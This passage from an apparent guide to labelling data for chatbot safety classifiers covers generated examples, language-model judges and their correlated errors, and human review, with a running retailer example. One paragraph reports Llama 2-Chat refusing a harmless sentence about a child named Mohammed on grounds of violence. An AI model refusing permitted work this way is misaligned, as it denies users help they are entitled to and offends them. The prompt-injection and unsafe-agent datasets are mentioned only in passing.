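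Stricter instructions can also backfire. When Lochstampfor and Roy added examples of a format that the scammer model should avoid, the model's use of that format rose from about 15% of its turns to about 40%. The retailer should therefore test a small batch of responses after each change to its instructions before generating thousands.

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generated queries about medical advice and self-harm, collected answers from four chatbots and had a language model rate them. Reviewers found 60 errors in a sample of 700 combinations of query, answer and rating. Since the ratings came after the answers, the published error rate of 8.57% mostly measures errors in machine labels rather than missed instructions. The share of generated queries that were off-topic is a closer equivalent to a missed instruction. Reviewers found no off-topic queries for medical advice,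 and 2% of the self-harm queries they checked were about mental health more generally.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough check of labels set in advance. Its dataset has 1,000 records of AI agents using software tools over several steps. The generator wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, and automatic filters removed implausible ones. Five reviewers then audited the dataset, with two checking each record and a third settling disagreements. They changed only 5 of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels.

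The detailed labels, which give the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm for each unsafe record, were much less reliable. The reviewers made 165 corrections to them, across 129 of the 497 unsafe records (26%). Some of the categories are hard even for people to assign. When three other annotators labelled 50 unsafe records, they matched the audited label about 85% of the time for the source and the harm, but only 67% for the type of failure.

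The reviewers could see the proposed labels, which may have made them less likely to object, so the true error rate for the safe-or-unsafe labels could be above 0.5%. Even so, GPT-5.4 agreed with the final labels on only 73.7% of the records when it judged them unaided. The instruction used to generate a record specifies where the risk is, while a judge that reads only the finished text has to find it. For a simple safe-or-unsafe label, this is an advantage of fixing the label first.

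That advantage depends on applying the label to the same unit of text that the instruction described. Yu, Liu and colleagues generated whole dialogues to show a risk, then split them into single exchanges and had three models check each one. In the final synthetic data, 1,749 of the 8,450 exchanges (about 21%) were labelled "safe", and these would have been mislabelled if each exchange had inherited its dialogue's label. The three models' majority vote agreed well with human reviewers (kappa of 0.82 on 1,720 exchanges).

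### What generated data leaves out

Some harms are missing from synthetic data because models refuse to write them. Yu, Liu and colleagues could not produce synthetic data for 13 of their 91 risk types. Six of these, including simulated child abuse and hate speech, failed because of refusals, even though the team had chosen DeepSeek R1 to write the dialogues because it refused less often than the alternatives. The other seven concern matters such as privacy policies and the contents of training data, which a conversation cannot show. Ilin and colleagues also used "uncensored" models to write unsafe queries.

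A team without a helpful-only version of its own chatbot will often have to do the same. The unsafe examples then come from whichever model will write them, and that model's mistakes may not resemble the chatbot's. The retailer's harms are mild enough that models should rarely refuse, but a model told to give bad advice about a ladder may write something more obviously bad than the chatbot ever would.

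A second gap arises because language models tend to generate typical cases. In the scam dataset, greetings from the "grandparent" scam appeared in 1,060 conversations about three other types of scam, nearly a quarter of the total for those types. Generated users also behave too neatly. Reviewers rated the realism of *ATBench* at 4.1 out of 5, but Li and colleagues note that its users tend to put all the background into one message, whereas real users may write less or spread the background over several messages.

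Planning for variety helps. Mazza and Levi found that accuracy rose quickly at first, then more slowly, as they used more of the variations their method had listed. Rashid and colleagues built queries from detailed topics and documents about real harms, which exposed more failures in all four chatbots than generic synthetic queries did. But a plan covers only the situations that a person or model has listed. A later section discusses how well a classifier trained on such data works on real conversations.

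The checks create a third gap. When a second model disagrees with a label, either the label is wrong or the case is hard, so a filter that removes every disagreement also removes hard cases with correct labels. Suppose 400 of the retailer's 2,000 generated responses are borderline, and the second model disagrees with 35% of those labels and 2% of the rest. The filter would remove 140 borderline responses and 32 clear ones. Borderline cases would fall from 20% of the dataset to 14%, and those left would be the easiest for the second model to classify. A test set filtered the same way would have the same gap, so it would not reveal the problem.

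*SingProbe Technical Report* keeps borderline cases only if they are "high-confidence", and Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping benign training queries away from the boundary, where they might add noise. Both choices make the labels cleaner but leave the classifier with less evidence about where the boundary is.

Revising a disputed case can have the same effect as deleting it. In one example from *BARRED*, the policy concerned customers who repeat a message three times. The generator wrote three similar questions about how a bet's payout changes, as an example of messages that don't count as repetition, but one judge classed them as repetition. The generator then replaced one of the questions with an unrelated one about cashing out early, and the judges accepted the case. The new label was easier to defend, but the training set lost an example of how similar two questions can be before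 they count as the same.

The retailer would do better to send the 172 disputed responses to a human reviewer, who could correct the wrong labels and keep the hard cases. At a minute each, reading them would take less than three hours.

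## Having a language model label real responses

Generated text may not resemble what customers and the chatbot write. The retailer can avoid this by taking responses from its own log, having a language model label them under the written policy, and training a small classifier on the results. But these labels weren't chosen before the responses were written, and the language model can make labelling errors that are hard to notice.

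### From a log to a training set

Foo and Khoo (2024), in *LionGuard*, describe the whole procedure for a classifier of unsafe text in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. The models they used are now several generations old, but the steps are still a good template:

1. Collect real text. Foo and Khoo gathered 8.9 million forum comments, few of them unsafe. They took 69,000 from threads that covered controversial topics or contained offensive words, and 69,000 from the rest.
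2. Turn the policy into a prompt. Theirs defined seven kinds of harm, explained local slang, gave labelled examples and told the model to check each kind of harm before answering.
3. Test the prompt and the models on text that people have labelled. The team labelled 200 difficult comments. Llama 2 called nearly all of them unsafe, so the team dropped it and kept GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2.
4. Label everything and combine the verdicts. The team kept only the 99,597 comments (72%) on which all three models agreed.
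5. Train a small classifier on the combined labels.

The first step matters even more for the retailer because unsafe responses are rare in its log. A random sample of 20,000 responses would contain only about 40. If the judge model is as accurate as the classifier described earlier (90% sensitivity and 99% specificity), about 85% of its "unsafe" labels would be wrong.

Now suppose that 100,000 of the logged responses mention chemicals, electricity or ladders, and that these include 1,600 of the 2,000 unsafe ones. If the retailer draws 10,000 responses from this group and 10,000 from the rest of the log, about 164 of them will be unsafe. If the judge is just as accurate on these harder topics, it would flag 148 of the unsafe responses and 198 safe ones. More than half of the "unsafe" labels would still be wrong, but a reviewer could check all 346 flagged responses in about six hours.

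LionGuard's results also show how machine labels can inflate a classifier's score. On a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, LionGuard scored 0.82 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.68. But the same three models labelled both the training and test data, so some of LionGuard's lead may reflect how well it learned their labelling patterns, including their mistakes.

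### Choosing the judges and the form of the label

A single judge is cheaper than a panel and easier to check. A panel offers some protection against one bad judge, as Llama 2 would have been, and its split votes help identify responses that a person should read. It may also give more accurate labels, depending on how often its members make the same mistakes.

The retailer also has to choose between a verdict and a probability. A language model produces text by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) turns the probabilities at the point of the verdict into a score:

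score = probability of "yes" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

Suppose the retailer asks whether a response is unsafe, and the model assigns a probability of 54% to "yes" in its various spellings, 36% to "no" and 10% to everything else. The score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60. Another response might score 0.98. The verdict is "yes" for both, but the retailer can use the scores to see that the first is less certain and have a person check it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the model's single most likely rating with the probability-weighted average of all possible ratings. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. This method needs a model whose provider makes token probabilities available.

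Asking the judge to reason before it answers can improve its verdicts, though not for every model. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had models rate the safety of 350 chatbot conversations that 112 people had also rated. When GPT-4 analysed each conversation first, the correlation between its safe-or-unsafe verdicts and the average human rating rose from 0.47 to 0.59. With Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.53.

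Reasoning also makes the probabilities less useful. In one example from *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), the model's probability that a safe input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) suggests that the model reaches its conclusion while reasoning and the verdict only copies it. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, weighted averages were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. A retailer that wants only verdicts should therefore test both versions on its own labelled examples, while one that wants to rank responses should probably start without reasoning.

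It may also help to ask the model to score parts or qualities of a response separately. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that judges that did this agreed with human labels more often than judges that gave one overall verdict.

Three judges can't tie on "safe" or "unsafe", but they can if the policy has a third label, such as "potentially harmful". Published datasets handle ties and split votes in several ways:

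- *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) left out cases where three models gave three different labels when it checked their majority vote against experts.
- *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) broke ties with a fixed order of priority based on the judges' size.
- *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) converted the combination of three verdicts into a five-level label.
- Ghosh and colleagues took the majority verdict on whether a response was unsafe but kept every harm category that any of the three models named.

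Foo and Khoo's rule of keeping only unanimous labels is the strictest. It gave more accurate labels than a majority vote on their 200 test comments, but it discarded the 28% of their data on which the models disagreed. As with the filters for generated text, this leaves few training examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe. A graded label keeps those examples and records the uncertainty. The retailer has only a few hundred flagged responses, so a person could settle the split votes.

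### How often machine labels match

Language models often disagree about whether a response is safe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three from the Qwen family. Each pair disagreed on 10–20% of the responses, even pairs from the same family. BeaverTails has no detailed labelling guidelines, so some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what "unsafe" means. A written policy with examples could reduce that disagreement.

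Agreement between judges can be much lower. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, three judges with 4 to 27 billion parameters gave the same label to only 22.4% of 275,966 outputs. When votes split this often, the choice of judges and the tie-breaking rule can change the results considerably.

Agreement with people looks better, but the reported figures often leave out the difficult cases. Foo and Khoo had 95 crowd workers label 11,997 of their comments, with three workers for each. They report that machine and human labels matched 94.1% of the time, but only on the 3,332 comments (28%) where all three workers agreed with each other and all three models did too. This figure also doesn't account for chance agreement, which matters because the models labelled only about 6% of the full dataset unsafe. In *GuardTrace-VL*, the majority vote matched expert labels 95.3% of the time, excluding three-way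 ties.

Studies that keep the difficult cases report lower figures. *BabelSafe* (2026) had ten people label each item in a sample that covered 13 language settings, and their individual labels matched the machine labels 81.6% of the time. For responses alone, the majority of the ten matched the machine label in 82.7% of cases, with ties counted as mismatches. *AICompanionBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.59 between models and a trained annotator who sorted conversations with AI companions into nine categories. The annotator then revised the labels with the models' predictions in view, so the final labels can't serve as an independent test of the models.

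People also disagree with each other, so a fair comparison needs a human benchmark. In the study by Movva and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of the 112 raters, which was higher than the median rater's correlation (0.51) but lower than that of the average of three randomly chosen raters (0.72). Current models may do better. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people rated unsafe, and in 17 of these the user had asked for advice and received an answer that looked harmless. Since the retailer's chatbot mostly gives advice, its reviewers should read some of the responses that the judge marks safe as well as those it flags.

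### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

If three judges made their mistakes independently, their agreement would be strong evidence. But language models learn from overlapping data and go through similar training, so they often make the same mistakes. Statisticians summarise the loss of information as an effective number of judges:

effective number = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

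Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated judges' errors are when they are asked to pick the response in a pair that the dataset marks as better. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, the correlation was 0.60 on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. That makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

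Combining strong and weak models helped a little. On the same pairs, a panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 71% of the time. Hossain and colleagues caution that this effective number of judges measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

Wrong reference labels in the dataset could explain part of the correlation, because judges that correctly reject a wrong label would all seem to make the same error. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels at random, the correlation among the ten small judges barely changed. However, real labelling mistakes are not random, so this test does not fully rule out that explanation.

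A label can also be wrong when every model agrees on it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model did at least as well as the panel on all three datasets. The exact figures may not carry over to safety labelling, because the task was different and included many sentences on which people disagree.

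The retailer's sample contains about 19,836 safe responses, and one judge with 99% specificity would wrongly flag 198 of them. If three such judges made independent errors, a majority vote would wrongly flag only 6. With an error correlation of 0.60, any two judges would both wrongly flag 0.6% of safe responses, so the majority would wrongly flag at least 120. The correlation comes from a different task and could be lower here, but a retailer that assumed independence would greatly underestimate the errors in its labels.

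The reason models share errors is less clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another type of automated judge. It suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading, conventions that the instructions leave out and similar training, but its data can't show which ones are responsible. A clearer policy could partly fix the first two.

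A judge can also make the same errors as the chatbot it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. If neither the retailer's chatbot nor its judge has learned that two cleaning products react, the judge will label the dangerous advice safe. Using a judge from a different model family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

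### A jury compared with two opposing questions

Besides adding judges, researchers can test a label by asking one model two opposing questions. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did this in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* to label the words that make a prompt unsafe, in prompts already labelled safe or unsafe. They asked GPT-4o-mini why a prompt was safe and which words showed it, then why the same prompt was unsafe and which words showed that. Each question assumes its own answer, and language models tend to go along with such assumptions. Islam and Surdeanu kept the word labels only if the model accepted the correct assumption and rejected the false one.

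They compared this method with a jury of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, which labelled a word unsafe only if all three agreed. They trained the same classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on words that a human expert had marked. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for the larger classifier.

| Test set | Trained on the jury's labels | Trained on labels from opposing questions |
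|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0 | 52.1 | 66.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| ToxicChat | 26.7 | 50.4 |

The jury did worse than the opposing questions on all three test sets, and it also did worse with a smaller classifier. But the two methods used different models, and only the opposing questions used each prompt's known label. The jury's unanimity rule may also have discarded many correct words, since even the expert and GPT-4o-mini often disagreed about where an unsafe phrase begins and ends. One expert labelled just 50 prompts for each test set. The experiment therefore shows that a jury is not always the better choice, but it does not show that opposing questions would label whole responses better than a jury of equally strong models.

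The retailer has no known labels to compare with, but it could still use this idea by asking its judge why a response is safe and then why it is unsafe. If the judge's answers agree with both assumptions, its verdict depends on the wording of the question, and a person should decide.

### A bias that every model shared

An average agreement rate can also hide errors that fall mainly on one kind of text. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether machine labels would show the same patterns as human ones, such as any rise in toxicity deeper in a comment thread. They used 1.25 million comments on news articles, which crowd workers had already labelled for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 and a Qwen model labelled all of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and four other open models labelled a sample of about 60,700.

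The crowd's labels and Haiku's labels showed opposite trends. With each level of reply, the share of comments labelled toxic fell by 0.12 percentage points in the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points in Haiku's. Haiku's rise adds up to 4.7 points between the first comment in a thread and the fifth level of replies, in a collection where the crowd labelled only 7.6% of comments toxic.

The main cause was the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Replies often address another commenter, so false flags became more common deeper in a thread. When Yue and Vance rewrote the comments in the third person, two thirds of that increase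 disappeared.

Haiku's false flags rose just as steeply among comments that no rater had found toxic or insulting, and raters who could see the comment being answered did not report a rise either. These results make it less likely, though still possible, that the models detected rudeness the crowd missed.

All seven models flagged comments with words like "you" too often, so combining them in a panel would not have removed the bias. Even when Yue and Vance set each model to flag as many comments as the crowd did, the models were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag non-toxic comments with four or more such words as those with none. At that setting, six of the seven models still distorted the trend by 0.18 to 0.49 points per level, while Gemma's distortion was indistinguishable from zero.

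Three attempts to improve Haiku's labels all increased the distortion: telling it that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, letting it reason at length, and adding eight labelled examples to the prompt. The examples raised its kappa with the crowd from 0.25 to 0.27, so a team that chose its prompt by overall agreement would have picked one that made the trend less accurate.

This bias may not affect the retailer, since a single "you" did not raise Haiku's false-positive rate in a set of chatbot dialogues, but a similar bias could. Suppose the retailer's judge tends to flag responses that contain safety warnings, because they mention injuries. The chatbot gives more warnings about electrical goods than about garden furniture, so the labels would make its electrical advice look more dangerous than it is. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to flag warnings. The retailer can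 check for this by having reviewers label some responses that contain warnings and some that don't, then comparing the judge's false-positive rates on the two groups.

### When a model overrules existing labels

Teams also use language models to correct a dataset's existing labels. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) trained safety classifiers for toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) on public datasets and private company data. They considered many of the original labels unreliable because the labels seemed to depend on keywords instead of context, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro reason about each example, explain its view and propose a label.

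Gemini changed 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels. It switched 9,738 from "Failed" (unsafe) to "Passed" (safe) and 341 the other way. It overturned 46% of the original "Failed" labels if the published class totals predate these changes, or 32% if the totals include them.

The published results don't show how often Gemini was right. Avinash and colleagues' explanation is plausible, because a keyword filter would produce mostly false alarms, and most of the changes removed "Failed" labels. But a model that is too lenient would also mostly remove "Failed" labels. The team checked samples of the changes and revised the process several times, but it reports no error rate from those checks. For images, but not for text, it kept every original "Failed" label to avoid losing unsafe examples.

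The classifiers' test scores can't settle the question either. The total of 48,218 texts matches the training and test sets combined, so Gemini apparently relabelled the test data as well. Protect had the highest accuracy in all four categories, ahead of GPT-4.1 and two dedicated safety models, but it was the only one trained on Gemini's labels, so its scores partly measure how well it reproduces those labels.

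One comparison in the study is less affected, because all its classifiers learned from the same labels. Classifiers trained to give only a label did better on text in all four categories than those trained to write out Gemini's reasoning first. So even if the retailer's judge reasons before labelling, its small classifier probably doesn't need to.

The team could have learned much more about the labels from a small human check. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the 9,738 texts that Gemini changed to "Passed", without seeing either label, and agreed with Gemini on 160. The team would then estimate that 80% of the changes were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%. That would mean Gemini had corrected most of the labels it changed but had also marked roughly 1,400 to 2,500 unsafe texts as safe.

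## Collecting human-reviewed labels

Human review is only as reliable as the reviewers' labels, and even experts often disagree about how harmful a piece of advice is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, faced this problem when it built a classifier for a trial of personal advice from AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 2,302 UK residents each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. The classifier checked every message from GPT-4o, and the system replaced flagged messages before participants saw them. To train the classifier, the institute had licensed professionals write the rules and grade thousands of examples.

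### Writing the rules

The institute began with nine advisers, including doctors, therapists and life coaches. In focus groups, they wrote grading guides for medicine, mental health, relationships and careers, and drafted scenarios for five levels of harm, from 0 (insignificant) to 4 (severe). They judged harm by how far the advice departed from best practice and how much psychological or physical damage it could do. GPT-4 then wrote 6,707 examples of user messages and advice, each intended to match one of the levels. The institute had professionals grade every example instead of relying on the intended levels as labels.

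A team whose chatbot is already running can read some of its responses before writing any rules. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of bias in Llama models, *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, and arrived at six labels. One was "harmful refusal", for a response that declines a request and gives an offensive reason. When asked to complete a harmless sentence about Mohammed signing up his children for an activity, Llama 2-Chat 70B refused on the grounds that it could not promote violence. It suggested an art class when the name was John. About 9% of that model's responses were harmful refusals. A toxicity classifier rated none of them toxic, and a rule that treats every refusal as safe would also miss them.

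Reviewers rarely need help with obvious cases, so the rules should include plenty of borderline ones. The retailer's might look like this:

| Response | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a drain cleaner and tells the customer to open a window | Safe | Nothing in the conversation suggests another chemical |
| Gives the same advice after the customer mentions having used bleach | Unsafe | The conversation makes the missing warning dangerous |
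| Explains how to replace a light switch and says only "be careful" | Unsafe | A general warning does not replace switching off the power |
| Declines to discuss any electrical work | Safe | The policy covers harm, and unhelpfulness is a separate problem |

Severity levels need definitions that reviewers can apply without guessing. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels partly on the help a harm would require. Minor harm passes without outside help, moderate harm requires professionals or the government, and severe harm requires national or international resources. On the retailer's scale, 1 could mean damage to property, 2 an injury that first aid can treat, and 3 an injury that needs hospital treatment. Severity is still harder to learn than a yes-or-no label. The paper's classifier was 93% accurate on safe versus unsafe and 85% accurate on severity, and it found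 only 47% of the minor cases.

Reviewers also need an option for cases that the rules do not settle. Ghosh and colleagues offered "Needs Caution" for ambiguous dialogues and "Other" for harms missing from their list, with a text box for describing them. The descriptions led to nine new categories, including malware and fraud. For training, the team counted "Needs Caution" as safe. Anyone who wants a stricter classifier can count it as unsafe instead, without relabelling the dialogues.

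### Choosing the reviewers

Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, can judge whether a remark is insulting about as well as anyone, but many of them will not know which cleaning products react with each other. If none of the workers reviewing an answer know this, they will all agree that a dangerous answer is safe.

The retailer does not need a chemist to read every response. A product safety specialist could write the rules and list the dangerous combinations, customer service staff could apply them, and the specialist could decide the cases the staff find difficult.

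Professionals can also write test cases. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke (2026) had three licensed clinicians write 100 conversations between users and an AI therapist. Szoke used them to test ASTRA, a system that prompts GPT-5 to look for eight kinds of risk. The clinicians made about half of the risks subtle, such as a user who talks about not waking up. ASTRA found every user who showed signs of self-harm, but only 74% of the cases in which the AI therapist responded badly to such signs (95% confidence interval 54% to 90%). Clinicians know how patients hint at suicide, so the users' side of these conversations is probably realistic. But the clinicians had to imagine the AI therapist's mistakes, and a real chatbot may make different ones.

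### Piloting the rules and measuring agreement

A pilot shows whether reviewers understand the rules in the same way. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six university students label the same 30 prompts before they finalised their guidelines. The retailer could have two reviewers label the same 100 responses, taking most of them from those that its judge model flagged so that enough are unsafe. Suppose the results are:

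| | Reviewer B: unsafe | Reviewer B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: unsafe | 26 | 14 |
| Reviewer A: safe | 14 | 46 |

The two reviewers agree on 72 of the 100 responses. Since each marked 40 as unsafe, chance would give 52% agreement, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. Of the 28 disagreements, 18 involve responses that give correct instructions but omit a warning, a case the rules do not mention. The retailer adds a rule that a missing warning makes a response unsafe if skipping the step it describes could injure someone.

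The reviewers have already discussed the first 100 responses, so they then label 100 new ones. Each reviewer again labels 40 responses unsafe, but this time they disagree on 12, and kappa rises to 0.75. The 95% confidence intervals for kappa are roughly 0.23 to 0.60 in the first round and 0.62 to 0.88 in the second, so the improvement is probably real. With 30 responses in each round, the intervals would have been almost twice as wide and would have overlapped.

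Adding a rule can also worsen detection in other categories. After the first 50 conversations, Szoke's team added harm to minors to the instructions that ASTRA and the human raters shared. On the next 50, ASTRA's sensitivity to rude or inappropriate remarks by the AI therapist was 55%, down from 79%. The drop may be due to chance because there were so few such cases, but it is a good reason to recheck all the categories after each revision.

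Published agreement figures vary widely:

| Study | Reviewers | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Licensed professionals and academic experts | Advice written by GPT-4, on five levels of harm | Kappa from 0.11 (mental health) to 0.35 (medicine) |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 12 trained annotators | Whole dialogues, by harm category | About 74%, without correction for chance |
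| Ferrao and colleagues | Six university students | Difficult prompts, as safe or harmful | Kappa of 0.55 |
| Szoke | A clinician and a research assistant | Whole conversations, for eight kinds of risk | Kappa of 0.78 on the first ten |

The agreement figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that students label better than doctors. The professionals had five levels to choose from, and the standard form of kappa treats a difference of one level as a complete disagreement. The students' prompts were unusually hard, while Szoke's raters answered yes-or-no questions about conversations that clinicians had written to show particular risks. The 74% is hard to compare with the other figures because the corresponding kappa depends on which choice it refers to. If it refers to a choice between safe and unsafe, and half the dialogues were unsafe, kappa is 0.48. If it refers to the choice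 among two dozen categories, chance agreement would be lower and kappa higher.

### Labelling independently and settling disagreements

After the pilot, reviewers should not see each other's labels, or the second reviewer will partly copy the first. They should not see a model's label either. Ji and colleagues report that combining human and AI labelling made their labels more consistent than those in an earlier dataset, but reviewers who see a model's label may simply defer to it.

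At the AI Security Institute, two professionals graded each example independently. The final grade depended on what happened next:

1. If the two grades differed by more than one level, a third expert graded the example without seeing them, and that grade was final.
2. Otherwise, the institute took the average of the two grades and rounded it.
3. It ignored graders whose overall kappa was below 0.21, so some examples kept only one grade.
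4. It removed examples on which the grades varied too much, which left 6,274.

The third and fourth steps make the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. A grader with a low kappa may be careless, or may be noticing problems that the others miss. In mental health, the average kappa was below the cutoff, so there was little consensus to measure any grader against. Removing disputed examples also removes hard cases, as it does when a model filters generated text.

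NVIDIA relied more on correcting its annotators as they worked. Ghosh and colleagues report that project leads rechecked at least 15 of every 100 items and returned their corrections with short explanations. The leads also kept an updated list of common questions and gave annotators a full day between batches to correct their own work. Correcting annotators this way catches a misunderstanding before it affects thousands of labels, but it also spreads the leads' own mistakes. The retailer could reduce that risk by having its specialist audit some of the leads' corrections.

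### How well the advice classifier worked

The institute used its graded examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model distinguished safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy on a test set of 440 examples, making about 18 errors. With prompting alone, the same model reached 77% (about 101 errors) and GPT-4o reached 93% (about 31 errors). Human labels clearly helped the small model, though its lead over GPT-4o is only about 13 examples. Fine-tuned models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters did about as well, at 96% and 97%.

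The 96% comes from an easier task than the classifier had in the trial. The institute counted levels 0 and 1 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as harmful, and left out level 2, which included the examples closest to the boundary. The full test set was split equally among the five levels, so this removed a fifth of it. The institute had already removed the examples the experts disagreed on most. The classifier's accuracy was 70% when it had to choose among all five levels, although most of its mistakes were between nearby levels. In the trial, GPT-4o could give advice at level 2, and the classifier had to pass or flag it although it had been given no labelled examples of that level.

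After the trial, the institute manually reviewed the flagged messages and concluded that 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the classifier, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one such message. The reviewers did not look for harmful messages that the classifier failed to flag, so these figures leave them out. If the classifier caught 80% of harmful messages, for example, the true rate would be about 0.11%.

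### Labels for the wrong piece of text

Careful reviewers can still produce bad training data if they label a larger piece of text than the classifier will judge. NVIDIA collected 86,736 labels for *Aegis2.0*, each for a whole dialogue, to keep the task manageable. A panel of three models then labelled the responses in unsafe dialogues, since a refusal would otherwise have been labelled "unsafe" because of the request before it.

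Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect of this correction by training one classifier on the panel's response labels and another on the labels inherited from the dialogues. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores for judging responses.

| Test set | Inherited dialogue labels | Panel's response labels |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| XSTest | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the panel, because NVIDIA chose its three models for their agreement with WildGuard, another safety classifier, and both test sets resemble WildGuard's training data. Even so, the gap is large, and scores for judging prompts changed much less. Machine labels did better here because the panel was asked the right question.

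The retailer should show its reviewers the whole conversation but ask them to label only the chatbot's last response. If it also wants to know which customers ask for dangerous things, it can have reviewers label the customer's message in a separate field.

### Why a changed label is not always a corrected one

Relabelling an existing dataset is another way to use human reviewers. Ferrao and colleagues took prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTrain, and had their students label them again without seeing the original labels. The resulting dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 labels for 1,275 prompts. The safe-or-harmful label changed for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% going from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Switches from safe to harmful were most common among adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request as something innocent such as a story.

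The team chose difficult prompts, so the 27.5% error rate does not apply to WildGuardMix as a whole. The team trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the data, then selected prompts from the rest to which the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. An appendix instead describes the prompts as ones that a strong safety model had got wrong. On either description, they are much harder than average. If, for example, 5% of WildGuardMix were this difficult and re-annotation changed 2% of the other labels, it would change only about 3% of the labels overall.

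Not every changed label is a correction. The students often disagreed with each other (kappa = 0.55), so a different student might have kept the original label. To see which labels were more useful, Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. Its average F1 was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the new ones. This favours the new labels only slightly, since similar averages in the study had a margin of error of about 0.01.

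### Protecting the reviewers

People who label safety data may spend weeks reading threats, abuse and descriptions of suicide. NVIDIA asked for volunteers, had them sign a form acknowledging the kind of material they would see, and told them what mental health support was available. Project leads also met each annotator regularly to check that they were still comfortable with the work.

Ferrao and colleagues let their students skip any prompt they did not want to label by pressing a "flag for removal" button, but students used the same button for nonsensical or repeated prompts. The team removed 222 of 1,946 labels, mostly because of these flags, but the total does not show how many prompts were upsetting. A separate button for upsetting prompts would protect reviewers just as well and show whether the worst material was disappearing from the dataset.

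Pay and working hours matter too. Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators at an estimated $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, more than twice the local minimum wage, for eight hours a day with weekends off. Eight hours is still a long time to spend reading harmful text. The retailer's log is mostly about paint and plumbing, but some customers will be abusive and a few may mention suicide. The retailer could remove customers' names and addresses, put warnings on such messages, mix them with ordinary ones and limit how many a reviewer sees in a day.

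### Carelessness, unclear rules and different values

The retailer's reviewers still disagreed on 12 responses after the second round. Some of these disagreements will be slips, where a reviewer missed a word or clicked the wrong button. The retailer can check for carelessness by repeating some clear cases a week later without telling the reviewers. A reviewer who often gives a different answer the second time may need a break, more training or a different job.

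When the rules are unclear, disagreements tend to cluster around one kind of response, as they did around missing warnings in the pilot, and a better rule reduces them. These clusters are easier to find when reviewers write a short reason for each label. Ferrao and colleagues had their students describe in one sentence what the user was trying to get. If two reviewers describe the same goal but choose different labels, they understood the text the same way and disagree about the harm.

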